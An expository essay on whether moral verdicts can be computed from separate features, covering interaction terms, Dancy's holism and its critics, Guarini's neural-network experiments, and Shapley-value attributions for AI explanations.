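# Can moral judgments be broken down into local features, or only made as a whole?

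## What it means to break a moral judgment into features

A moral judgment is decomposable if someone can work out the verdict on an act from the contributions of its separate features. A feature is any describable element of a case, such as a word in a report, a region of a photograph, an act, or a circumstance. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about how moral reasons combine, and psychologists have measured how people weigh good deeds against bad ones. The question also arises for AI systems that judge acts, and for software that explains those judgments to the systems' supervisors.

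Cutting a person with a blade is a crime when an attacker does it on the street, but it is treatment when a surgeon does it with the patient's consent. Two features are enough to describe both cases, cutting (K) and surgery (S), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The table gives each combination a made-up wrongness score W, where a positive number means wrong and a negative number means good.

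| | No surgery (S = 0) | Surgery (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting (K = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cutting (K = 1) | 10 | −10 |

The top right cell shows a consenting patient on the operating table before anyone has made an incision. Cutting is a local feature, since an observer can pick it out without describing the rest of the scene. A feature's valence is whether it counts for or against an act. Philosophers took the word from chemistry (Berker 2007, *Particular Reasons*). Here the valence of cutting depends on where it happens.

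An additive rule gives each feature one fixed contribution and sums them: W = a + bK + cS. The street without a cut fixes a at 0, the stabbing fixes b at 10, and the theatre without a cut fixes c at 0. Nothing is left to adjust, and the rule gives the surgeon's incision a score of 10 when it should be −10. Epidemiologists measure this kind of gap with an interaction contrast, which *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines as the value for both factors together, minus the value for each alone, plus the value for neither. For the blade that comes to −10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −20, and a contrast of zero would have meant that the additive rule fits. The −20 is the interaction, the part of the verdict that depends on the two features jointly. Put it into the rule as a product term and all four scores come out right:

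W = 10K − 20KS

Another repair is to drop K and S and describe the scenes with "non-surgical cutting" (N) and "surgical cutting" (C). Then W = 10N − 10C, which is a plain sum. This changes the list of features but not the acts or the verdicts. N and C are compound features, meaning that each is defined as a combination of other features.

Changing the scale of the scores can remove many interactions, but not a reversal. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the baseline risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both 43.1 times. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 times, which is compatible with the data, but multiplying the risks predicts 221.3, which is not. The same data therefore show no clear interaction on an additive scale and a large one on a multiplicative scale.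 In a reversal, a feature changes the score in opposite directions, as when cutting raises it in the street and lowers it in the theatre. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order keeps both changes, and an additive rule can move the score in only one direction. The paper also gives a medical example, in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (1.54 times) and a lower one among obese women (0.67 times). A case is a context reversal when an added circumstance flips the valence of a feature or the verdict itself.

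A data set that records only "wrong" or "not wrong" can hide all this. An additive rule can label all four scenes correctly: add 10 for cutting, subtract 10 for surgery, and call the act wrong if the total is above zero. If the surgeon's incision gets a third label, "good", the additive rule fails again.

### Four grades of decomposability

Rules for moral verdicts can be more or less decomposable, and it helps to separate four grades.

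- Additive: the verdict is a sum of fixed contributions, one per feature. Berker's example is a simple utilitarianism that adds up the pleasure an act brings about and subtracts the pain.
- A few interactions of low order: the sum also contains some joint terms, each involving only two or three features. The rule 10K − 20KS belongs here.
- A finite rule over compound features: someone can write the rule down, but it needs features built out of many others, with exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* has an example that starts this way: killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except when the defender overreacts.
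- No finite rule: however long the rule, it gets some cases wrong. In Berker's terms, the function from reasons to verdicts is "not finitely expressible".

The second grade holds that nearly all combinations of features contribute nothing. This is a strong claim, since twenty features form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. It may be true of much of what language models do. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe model outputs as often driven by a small number of interactions, most of them among fewer than five inputs.

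Only the last grade is irreducible holism. People easily confuse it with holism about reasons, the view associated with Jonathan Dancy that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. In the blade example, cutting changes valence, as holism about reasons allows, but the whole rule still fits on one line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), defenders of moral principles likewise reply that the behaviour of reasons can vary with context and still follow a codifiable pattern. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, treat variable valence and the absence of finite principles as logically independent claims, and name philosophers who accept either one without the other.

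A rule can switch between ways of combining its inputs and still be a single rule. Berker gives the example of a function that adds two natural numbers if both are even and multiplies them otherwise. The method changes with the context, but this is one function that can be defined in a sentence.

An irreducible holist has to say that no finite list of relevant features is enough to settle every moral judgment. If there were a fixed finite list, with each feature either present or absent, a table with one row for every combination would give every verdict, and a finite table is a finite rule. Someone could still write a rule by counting each entire situation as one feature and adding a clause for every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides of the philosophical debate refuse to call that a principle, because it strings together a huge number of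 alternatives, is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

### The choice of features

The other three grades all depend on the vocabulary used. The blade example moved from low-order interaction to plain addition when two compound features replaced K and S. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives a clearer case. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth, and it explodes only if the switches end up in opposite positions. Both are up, and at each site a villain is trying to get past the guards to flip the switch. There is reason to panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both or neither do. Suppose each villain scores 1 for getting through and −1 for failing, with weights w₁ and w₂, and panic is right when the weighted sum is zero or more. The sum must then be negative if both get through, so w₁ + w₂ < 0,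 and also if neither does, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist.

Keeling also offers a defence of the additive view. Its defender can answer that the reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that the villains succeeded, and that addition gives the right result when that single feature is counted. Philosophers often make this move. Cullity and Holton describe opponents of variable valence who say that the real reason to act was innocuous enjoyment, which always counts in favour, rather than enjoyment as such.

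Engineers deliberately make new features by combining old ones. Google's *Categorical data*, a lesson on machine learning, presents these "feature crosses" as a way for a linear model to capture interactions, but warns against crossing features that are already sparse. Fully crossing twenty yes-or-no features produces over a million compound features, exactly one of which is present in any case. A sum over them is still additive, but it is a lookup table, and nobody could learn a weight for a combination that has never occurred.

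The choice of features can also make decomposition trivial. If "wrongful cutting" counts as a feature, the rule is additive but uninformative, because anyone who applies the feature has already made the moral judgment. The claim that moral judgments can be broken into features is only interesting when someone can identify the features without knowing the verdict.

Researchers who study the insides of language models have also faced the question of whether one vocabulary is better justified than the rest. They use sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. They illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries,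 three colours and three shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, with "blue square" as a single entry, because the training method rewards using fewer entries at a time. In a real model, they broke an entry for "Einstein" down into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". They advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that some vocabularies are privileged. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until they have to call a tree with no sidewalk a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They prove that if a model's representations are built from sparse features in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly needs at least twice as many entries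 to describe some inputs. In tests on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared at all five larger dictionary sizes, up to 131,072 entries, which is real evidence that the choice of vocabulary is not arbitrary.

The privileged vocabulary may contain the best features for describing cases, yet be a poor one for adding up their wrongness. "Surgical cutting", like "sidewalktree", combines two things that can occur separately. Some cuts aren't surgical, and some surgical patients haven't been cut yet, so an economical language would keep "cutting" and "surgery" as separate words. Those two features interact in the verdict, because how much a cut adds to an act's wrongness depends on whether it is part of surgery.

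One common argument for irreducible holism is still somewhat subject to this relativity, which holism is supposed to avoid. According to the argument, evaluative concepts such as cruelty are "shapeless", meaning that no finite combination of our descriptive concepts covers exactly the acts they apply to. Cullity and Holton point out that this is a fact about the descriptive concepts people happen to have, and that it would be hard to show that no other descriptive concepts could cover those acts. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors unconnected with evaluation can explain the appearance of shapelessness. To show that moral judgments are irreducible in any vocabulary, a holist has to rule out every finite vocabulary, including ones nobody has thought of.

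### Four separate questions

The question of whether moral judgment can be broken down into features has at least four meanings, and answering it in one sense does not settle it in the others. It can be about how moral reasons bear on what is right, how people combine considerations when they judge, how an AI model gets from its input to a verdict, or about the report that an explanation method produces.

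*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier psychology research which found that when someone has done both good and bad deeds, the worst deed dominates people's judgment and the good ones only partly compensate. A utilitarian who thinks pleasures and pains simply add up can accept this finding and call it a bias.

People and models also differ in their moral judgments. Zhang and colleagues asked ten language models who was morally better, a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong or a person with two minor virtues. On five such comparisons, 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same side every time.

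The fourth question requires a definition of attribution, which is the score that an explanation method gives a feature for its part in a model's output. The feature can be a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. A common method is to hide the feature, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If a model scored the street scene at 10, and at 0 with the blade hidden, the blade would get an attribution of 10. In the theatre, the same procedure would give the blade −10. Methods differ in which other features they hide at the same time. The best known, the Shapley value, averages the feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

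Reviewers check an AI system's judgments and can overrule them. Someone reviewing flagged photographs cannot follow the model's computation and may have little time for each image. Highlighting the part with the highest attribution shows the reviewer where to look, and if the highlighted object is a scalpel, the reviewer has probably found a mistake. Attributions also help developers debug a model.

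But an attribution can misdescribe the model it comes from. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The model they examined correctly classified it as praise by interpreting "never" and "fails" together. Methods that score one word at a time gave each word its own positive score, which hid the interaction between them. Even a perfectly accurate attribution would not settle the ethical question, since a model can count a blade against an act when the blade is no reason against it.

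### What each kind of evidence can show

A philosophical counterexample can refute a particular rule in a particular vocabulary, as the bomb example does, but it cannot show that no finite rule exists. Any finite set of cases fits some finite rule, even if that rule is only a list of the cases and their verdicts. Every experiment and benchmark also contains finitely many cases, so support for irreducible holism has to come from argument.

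Experiments on people can vary two features independently and fill in a table like the one for the blade. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits a point that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. If a feature's effect grows or shrinks with context but never reverses, the interaction may come from the response scale and not from the mind. For example, two wrongs that each score 8 on a ten-point scale cannot score 16 together. The response scale cannot explain a crossover, in which a feature makes an act worse in one context and better in another.

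Tests of models can use the same design with far more comparisons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the sum of a model's ratings for two single acts explained 73% of the variation in its ratings of people who had done both. This is weak evidence that the model adds, because the sum will predict ratings well under almost any rule in which every act counts. A much better test is to compare pairs of acts whose sums are nearly equal. When the study did this, every model gave the higher rating to the pair that combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong.

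Researchers can test whether a component inside a model affects its verdict by copying the component's output from one version of a prompt into another and checking whether the answer shifts. Establishing what the component responds to is harder. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that all 14 models it covers have components whose copied output shifts the moral answer. It distinguishes three things such a component might be responding to: moral content, normative judgment of any kind (including etiquette and prudence), or just the word "morally".

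Image benchmarks and content moderation records can show that context reversals occur outside thought experiments, and whether a model or moderator noticed them. They are a poor guide to how often reversals happen, because benchmark designers look for difficult images and most of the moderation cases that get written up are disputed.

The accuracy of an attribution does not determine whether it helps reviewers. A reviewer could misread a faithful score, or catch an error because an inaccurate highlight happened to fall on the right object. To find out whether attributions help, researchers have to compare the decisions of reviewers who see the highlights with those of reviewers who do not, on cases where the correct verdict is known.

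## The philosophical dispute over whether reasons keep their force in every context

Much of the philosophical literature on how moral reasons combine starts from W. D. Ross, who proposed in 1930 that there are seven basic kinds of duty, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts for something but can be outweighed by another. On this view, the fact that an act would break a promise counts against it even when the act would save a life. For Ross, the right act is the one with the best balance of duties in its favour.

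Berker notes that this suggests simple adding and subtracting at the last step. But Ross also held that no general rules fix how weighty a duty is, so a promise may weigh more in one case than in the next, and someone has to judge how much. An additive rule needs a fixed contribution from each feature, which Ross doesn't supply. If the weights follow no rule, no finite rule can produce the verdicts either. In that case, his theory falls in the last of the four grades of decomposability, even though all seven duties keep their valence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties, meaning he accepts principles about them, and a particularist about overall duty.

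### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In 1903, G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and so does awareness by itself, but awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

In Moore's account, the parts keep their values wherever they occur, and the surplus belongs to the combination. For two parts x and y, the value of the whole is ax + by + cxy, where a and b are fixed. If Moore is right, adding the values of the parts doesn't give the value of the whole, but in this example one joint term, cxy, makes up the difference. His account doesn't limit how many combinations can carry a surplus, so it allows much more complicated rules but doesn't require them.

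Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked a common way of testing whether a factor matters morally, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. Brown, in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls James Rachels's 1975 argument about euthanasia perhaps the most famous example. Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who comes to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

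Rachels can generalize from this pair to every other pair only with what Kagan calls the additive assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of Kagan's objections. The first is that in another, equally well-matched pair, the killing seems far worse than the letting die, so if the method were valid, the two pairs would prove both that killing is worse and that it is not. The second is that moral factors might multiply or combine in some other way instead of adding up.

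A philosopher who assumed that moral factors add together would be misled if they actually multiply. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the harm to the victim, multiplied by 1 for killing or 0.4 for letting die, then by 0 if the agent is resisting an attack by the victim and 1 if not. For a harm of 10, killing scores 10 and letting die scores 4 in an ordinary case, but both score 0 in self-defence. If the philosopher looked only at the self-defence pair, they would conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters.

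Philosophers still disagree over such pairs. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill compares his own cases, in which killing seems worse, with those of Rachels and Kopeikin, in which it seems no different, and infers that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. If Kagan is right that a factor's effect in one setting does not fix its effect in another, both could be correct. Kagan's argument, if it succeeds, rules out the additive grade and means that a single minimal pair can't establish a factor's general weight. It doesn't show that there are many interactions or that they follow no rule.

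### Dancy's holism

Moore let the value of a whole vary while the values of its parts stayed fixed. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that the values of the parts vary too. As Hooker (2013) reports in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Dancy, the argument concerns a part that has no value of its own but is necessary to a valuable whole. People have reason to preserve the whole, and therefore the part. Dancy thinks values and reasons necessarily go together, so the part must have value in that setting. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that this threatens Dancy's own distinction between things that are valuable and conditions that merely allow them to be valuable. Such conditions can be worth protecting without being valuable themselves.

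Dancy's best-known examples are about reasons for action. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (Berker 2013), a teaching handout, includes several. If Ann has borrowed a book from Ben, that is ordinarily a reason for her to return it to him. But if Ben stole the book from a library, Dancy says, the fact that she borrowed it from him gives her no reason at all to return it to him. This is stronger than saying that the library's claim outweighs Ben's.

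Dancy distinguishes the borrowing, which is the reason, from other facts that affect whether it is one and how strong it is. With two made-up details, an exam and a spare copy, the book case can illustrate all four kinds:

- An enabler makes it the case that another fact is a reason. Ben's owning the book enables the borrowing to count.
- A disabler makes it the case that another fact is not a reason, as Ben's theft does.
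- An intensifier strengthens a reason. Perhaps Ben needs the book for an exam tomorrow.
- An attenuator weakens a reason. Perhaps Ben has a spare copy.

None of these roles puts the case beyond a simple rule. Let B, T and E equal 1 if Ann borrowed the book, if Ben stole it, and if he has an exam. Suppose the reason normally has strength 5 and the exam doubles it. Its strength is then

5B(1 − T)(1 + E) = 5B + 5BE − 5BT − 5BTE.

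The disabler multiplies the reason's weight by zero, and the intensifier doubles it. Their combined effect can be written as a sum of one term for the reason alone and three joint terms, each involving two or three features.

Cruelty can even reverse the valence of pleasure. The pleasure an act would bring someone is often a reason to do it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, Dancy claims, his pleasure is a reason against it. Berker adds "flippers" to Dancy's list to cover such cases. A flipper is still only an interaction between features. In the expression 3P − 8PC, where P is pleasure and C is cruelty, pleasure has a value of +3 ordinarily and −5 when someone takes it in cruelty.

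Berker points out that a utilitarian can reject Dancy's description of this case by insisting that the boy's pleasure still counts in favour of the act, and explaining the contrary intuition as a judgment about the boy. Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, discusses a related argument by Noah Lemos. Lemos says that a wicked person's enjoyment of cruelty is so bad because he gets a benefit he ought not to have, so the pleasure must be a good. Hooker answers that a pleasure can benefit the person who has it and still have no moral value, or negative moral value. That seems right, and it keeps Lemos's argument from refuting Dancy's example, although it doesn't prove Dancy correct.

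More recently, Dancy has argued by comparing moral reasons with other kinds of reasons. If something looks red to a person, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. If the person knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same experience is a reason to believe that it isn't red. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic. Hooker replies that the full reason for the belief may include the normal conditions as well as the experience, in which case it always supports the belief. He also doubts the comparison, because someone who rightly breaks a promise to deal with an emergency still owes an apology, whereas an outweighed reason for belief may have no such lasting effect.

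If Dancy is right about even one reversal, no additive rule over the original features can be correct. His examples don't require anything beyond the second grade.

### From holism to particularism

Particularism requires more than the claim that a feature's valence can change with context. Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, states a minimal version of the view, whose two central claims are that no finite description of the facts guarantees that a feature has a particular valence, and that none guarantees a verdict. Together these claims amount to the fourth grade. Hicks shows that the first claim entails holism. Holism doesn't entail the first claim, since the formula for Ann's book lets a reason vanish in some contexts and states exactly when it does.

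McKeever and Ridge, two of particularism's main critics, use a historical example to argue that a principle can determine how a reason's force varies. On their reading of Immanuel Kant, the fact that an act would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with Kant's supreme principle of morality, and counts for nothing otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". His critics say this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that malice makes a difference. If McKeever and Ridge are right, holism is compatible with a finite rule over compound features, or with something simpler.

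A defender of constant reasons can also count the context as part of the reason. On this view, Ann's full reason to return the book is that she borrowed it from Ben and he rightfully owned it, which always counts in favour of returning it. Dancy objects that this will require further additions, because enablers may need enablers of their own and each can have disablers. The reason could grow until it includes nearly everything about the situation, which would make it useless to anyone trying to decide what to do.

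Berker replies in the handout that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. This is some evidence that the rules can be short, but it is limited because philosophers choose examples that readers can take in at once. Dancy can also say that even if the additions do stop, there is no reason to think they must. But this supports only the modest claim that reasons needn't be constant, which is one reason Dancy restated his position, on Berker's account. He now defines particularism as the view that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. That claim could be true even if the correct moral theory is additive.

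*In the balance* (Fehige 2005), a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, shows how much an additive view can recover. In its example, someone thinks that pain is bad but that it is good for murderers to suffer, so that a punished murder is better than an unpunished one. Fehige gives the murder a value of −10, the pain −2, and the combination of the two +3. Negative numbers are bad in this table, unlike in the one for the surgeon.

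| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| No murder | 0 | −2 |
| Murder | −10 | −9 |

A holist says that pain is worth −2 in the top row of the table and +1 in the bottom row. An atomist (Dancy's term for someone who thinks a feature's contribution never changes) says that pain is worth −2 in both rows and that the combination of features in the bottom row adds 3. Both descriptions fit all four cells.

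Fehige suggests that there may be a "translation theorem" between the two camps. Such a translation exists for features that are either present or absent, since anyone can rewrite a table of values as a sum of fixed terms, one for each combination of features. The number of terms doubles with each added feature, so the translation may not be a useful theory. But because it exists, no verdict about punishment can settle whether the murder reverses the value of the pain or the value of punishment outweighs the pain. Fehige thinks the two sides may be left arguing about which description is more natural. His construction is additive because it counts the combination as an item in its own right. If murder and pain are the only items counted, it belongs in the second grade.

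### Features that might never change valence

Hooker argues that particularists lose the argument over examples because a generalist can always specify the relevant feature more precisely. Pleasure may count for some acts and against others, but non-sadistic pleasure always counts in an act's favour and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. Keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, provided that the promise was morally permissible and nobody obtained it by coercion or deception. Hooker allows the generalist to say either that harm always counts against an act, though other considerations may outweigh it, or that it does so except in cases of justified punishment, protecting the innocent, respecting people's informed wishes, and legitimate competition.

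These are compound features, and if the list is finite they give a finite rule for valence. They may not give one for verdicts, because Hooker defends a theory like Ross's, on which people still need judgment when considerations conflict. Some of the refinements also use moral words, such as "justified" and "legitimate", and a particularist will reply that nobody can define these in non-moral terms. Hooker answers that some principles need no such words. For example, he says it always counts against an act if a self-conscious person who doesn't threaten anyone's physical security would die involuntarily because of it.

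McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, agree with Dancy about many features but think that some never stop counting against an act. They accept that lying can be harmless in a children's game that requires it, but hold that causing someone else undeserved harm always counts against an act. An obvious objection is that if someone threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless the agent inflicts it on one, the fact that the act would cause undeserved harm seems to be a reason to do it. McNaughton and Rawling accept this, but say that the same fact is still a reason against the act. A case in which a feature counts in favour of an act therefore does not show that it has stopped counting against it, and a single score for the feature would record only the difference between its weight for and its weight against.

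If McNaughton and Rawling are right, holism fails for at least one feature. This doesn't place moral judgment in any of the four grades, since the weight of undeserved harm could still vary without a rule. "Undeserved" is also a moral term, so someone has to make part of the moral judgment before applying the principle. McNaughton and Rawling concede that some of their constant reasons may be uninteresting, since the idea of fidelity already implies that there is always reason not to breach it. They also concede to Dancy that they have no argument that moral thinking needs constant reasons, though they think such reasons exist.

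Dancy's alternative is the default reason, a feature that counts in a certain direction unless something prevents it. If an act causes pain, for example, we need an explanation only when the pain doesn't count against the act. This idea is partly a reply to McKeever and Ridge, who complain that particularists give pain the same status as the colour of someone's shoelaces, since either could matter in some context. Hicks replies that particularists need not say that every feature can matter. They can deny that there are finite rules for pain and also that shoelace colour is ever a moral reason.

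Hooker's other main objection is about trust. Patty, a farmer, asks a neighbour to help get her crop in now and promises to help with the neighbour's next month. The neighbour knows nothing about her except that she lives by particularism, and neither the law nor her reputation will make her keep her word. When the time comes, Patty may decide that her promise is no reason to help, and any fact could lead her to that conclusion. Gerry, who accepts Ross's kind of principles, will give his promise at least some weight. Hooker concludes that the neighbour should make the deal with Gerry, and that a society benefits from shared principles. This is a good reason to commit to rules, but it is weaker evidence about how moral reasons combine, because such a commitment could be useful even if no finite set of rules got every case right.

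### Berker's objection

Berker argues that particularists have no coherent idea of a reason because they combine holism with the claim that no finite formula derives the verdict from the reasons in a case. He compares this with a version of Newton's physics in which the pull of one particle on another depends on every other particle present, and no formula combines the pulls into a total force. In ordinary Newtonian physics, the pull depends only on the two particles' masses and positions, and the pulls add up. In Berker's version, it is unclear what it means to say that one particle pulls another.

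Berker considers four accounts of what a reason is and argues that particularists can't accept any of them.

On one account, a reason for an act is a fact that would settle the matter in the act's favor if no other reasons were present. Whether a fact would do so alone does not depend on what else is present in a given case. A reason in this sense therefore counts in favor of the act in every context, which contradicts holism.

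On the second account, a reason for an act is a fact whose removal would make the act less right. Hiding a feature from an AI model and measuring the change in its output is a similar test. Holists reject this account because removing one fact may change how the others count. In Dancy's example, friendship may be a reason to do a favour for a friend, even though doing the same favour for someone who was not a friend would be better still.

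On the third account, a reason for an act contributes to its being right. This makes sense if reasons add up, and under some other rules for combining them, but not under all. Suppose two reasons have signed strengths r₁ and r₂, and the total support for an act is r₁² + r₂. A reason against the act with r₁ = −3 then adds 9 to the support for it. To rule this out, particularists would have to know that strengthening a reason for an act never makes the act less right. Berker doubts that they can know this about the function that combines reasons while insisting that nobody can write that function down.

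On the fourth account, a reason is just something that counts in favour of an act, with no mention of rightness. Berker thinks this account has the same difficulty, since something still has to determine which act the reasons favour overall.

If particularists accepted a finite formula for combining reasons, they would be accepting moral principles of the kind they reject. Berker thinks it would fit their view better to stop treating reasons as basic and say that the whole situation determines the verdict. But they would then lose their main argument, which starts from the behaviour of individual reasons. If Berker's objection succeeds, it undermines the usual argument for the fourth grade but doesn't show that the fourth grade is false. He suspects that if a view of this kind were true, nobody could establish it.

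### Learning moral terms from finitely many cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith attack the fourth grade in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who judges an act wrong because it breaks a promise, then right on learning that it saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Descriptive information changes the verdict each time, and they argue that it must do so according to some pattern.

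The argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from the premise that two situations alike in every natural respect must be alike morally. So there is some true statement of the form "if an act has natural features N, it is right", although N might be an endless list of alternatives (N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on). People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it competently to new cases. If the alternatives had nothing in common, the examples could not teach people how to judge new cases. Since people are competent, the alternatives must share something that a finite mind can grasp, and a statement of what they share is a moral principle.

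If this works, it rules out the fourth grade and leaves a finite rule of some kind. It doesn't show that the rule is short or additive, or that anyone can put it into words.

Dancy replies that people can learn a concept without finding anything common to all its instances. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. People learn what is typical of birds and count something as a bird if it has enough of the typical properties. They might learn "right" in the same way. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also concludes that the learning argument fails and that particularism therefore remains viable.

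The reply shows that learners don't need one property shared by every right act. But it doesn't restore the fourth grade, because "has enough of the typical properties" can be a finite rule. If each property has a fixed weight and the total must pass a threshold, the rule is even additive. To support particularism, Dancy would have to add that what counts as typical or similar also varies without any finite pattern, which again makes it hard to see how anyone learns it.

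Other particularists compare moral knowledge to perception or skill. John McDowell says a virtuous person sees situations in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. McKeever and Ridge answer that a fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules. They also argue that a person who judges reliably in a full range of new situations must be responding to a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. Their critics doubt that anyone's practical wisdom extends that far. On one such view, practical wisdom is a broad skill that can fail in entirely new circumstances. If so, people's competence is evidence of a pattern only in cases like those they know.

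### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A network adjusts the strengths of its connections until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody programs a moral rule into it. The philosopher Guarini tested this suggestion by training small networks to classify cases of killing and allowing to die.

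The cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, two possible acts, six motives and eight consequences. The network receives a description one phrase at a time, for instance "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then a motive. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that process the input, and one output unit. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' last state, so the network retains information about earlier phrases. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

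Guarini tried two ways of training the networks. In the first, the target output stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In the second, the network had to classify the case as each phrase arrived. The second method was always faster, and it trained some networks that the first could not. Guarini used it for the later simulations, which had 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

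To see what the network had learned, Guarini treated the state of its 24 hidden units after each case as a point in 24-dimensional space and looked for the directions in which the points varied most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction of greatest variation. The network had also arranged the cases by similarity, although its training included no information about which cases were alike.

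Guarini argues that contributory standards describe the network's behaviour better than thoroughgoing particularism does. Under a contributory standard, a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can depend on the rest of the case. This is a middle position between atomism and Dancy's holism. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini adds that such standards can be short enough for people to survey, and that they describe the dimensions along which moral cases resemble one another. Dancy's appeal to similarity would then depend on features that always count in the same direction.

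The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Requiring a verdict at every stage trains the network on how each new phrase changes the verdict, which may bias it toward treating features as separate contributions. The people who labelled the cases also determined what the network could learn. No result could have supported the fourth grade, because a trained network of this size is itself a finite formula with fewer than a thousand connection strengths. A network that classified well without giving features stable contributions would at most have supported Dancy's narrower claim that learners don't need principles.

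The network also leaves out moral reasoning that depends on comparing cases. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if the person disconnects within nine months. Thomson argues that if it is permissible to disconnect, abortion is also permissible when the pregnancy results from rape, because in both cases someone has made one life depend on another by force. Guarini trained the network to classify as permissible allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, and as impermissible killing someone for the same purpose. He argues that one of the killing cases, though classified as impermissible, can still count as more similar to the permissible cases if the measure of distance accounts for how widely each group is spread.

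Some people change their minds about abortion when they notice such a similarity. Guarini's network could not revise its verdicts this way, because it takes in one case at a time and outputs one verdict. Guarini had to compare the cases himself, using records of the network's hidden units. A network that revised its own verdicts by analogy would need an additional mechanism for comparing two cases.

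## What a score per feature can and cannot say when features interact

Software that explains an AI model's verdict usually gives each feature one number. When features interact, the software has to divide their joint effect between them, and the standard method comes from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features of an input as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

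The calculation needs a score v(T) for every subset T of the n features, which is the model's output when only the features in T are present. Adding feature i to a subset T changes the score by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the Shapley value of i as a weighted sum of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ [1 / (n × C(n − 1, t))] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

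The sum runs over every subset T that leaves out i, t is the number of features in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of such subsets of size t. This gives the same result as averaging over all orders of arrival.

The surgeon's incision has only two features, cutting and surgery, which can be taken in two orders. The score is 0 with neither feature, 10 with cutting alone, 0 with surgery alone and −10 with both.

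| Order of arrival | Effect of cutting | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, then surgery | 10 − 0 = 10 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Surgery, then cutting | −10 − 0 = −10 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −10 |

Cutting gets a score of 0, although it moves the verdict by +10 in the street and by −10 in the theatre, because the Shapley value averages the two. These numbers match two of the accounts of a reason that Berker considered: the effect a fact would have alone, and the difference its removal would make.

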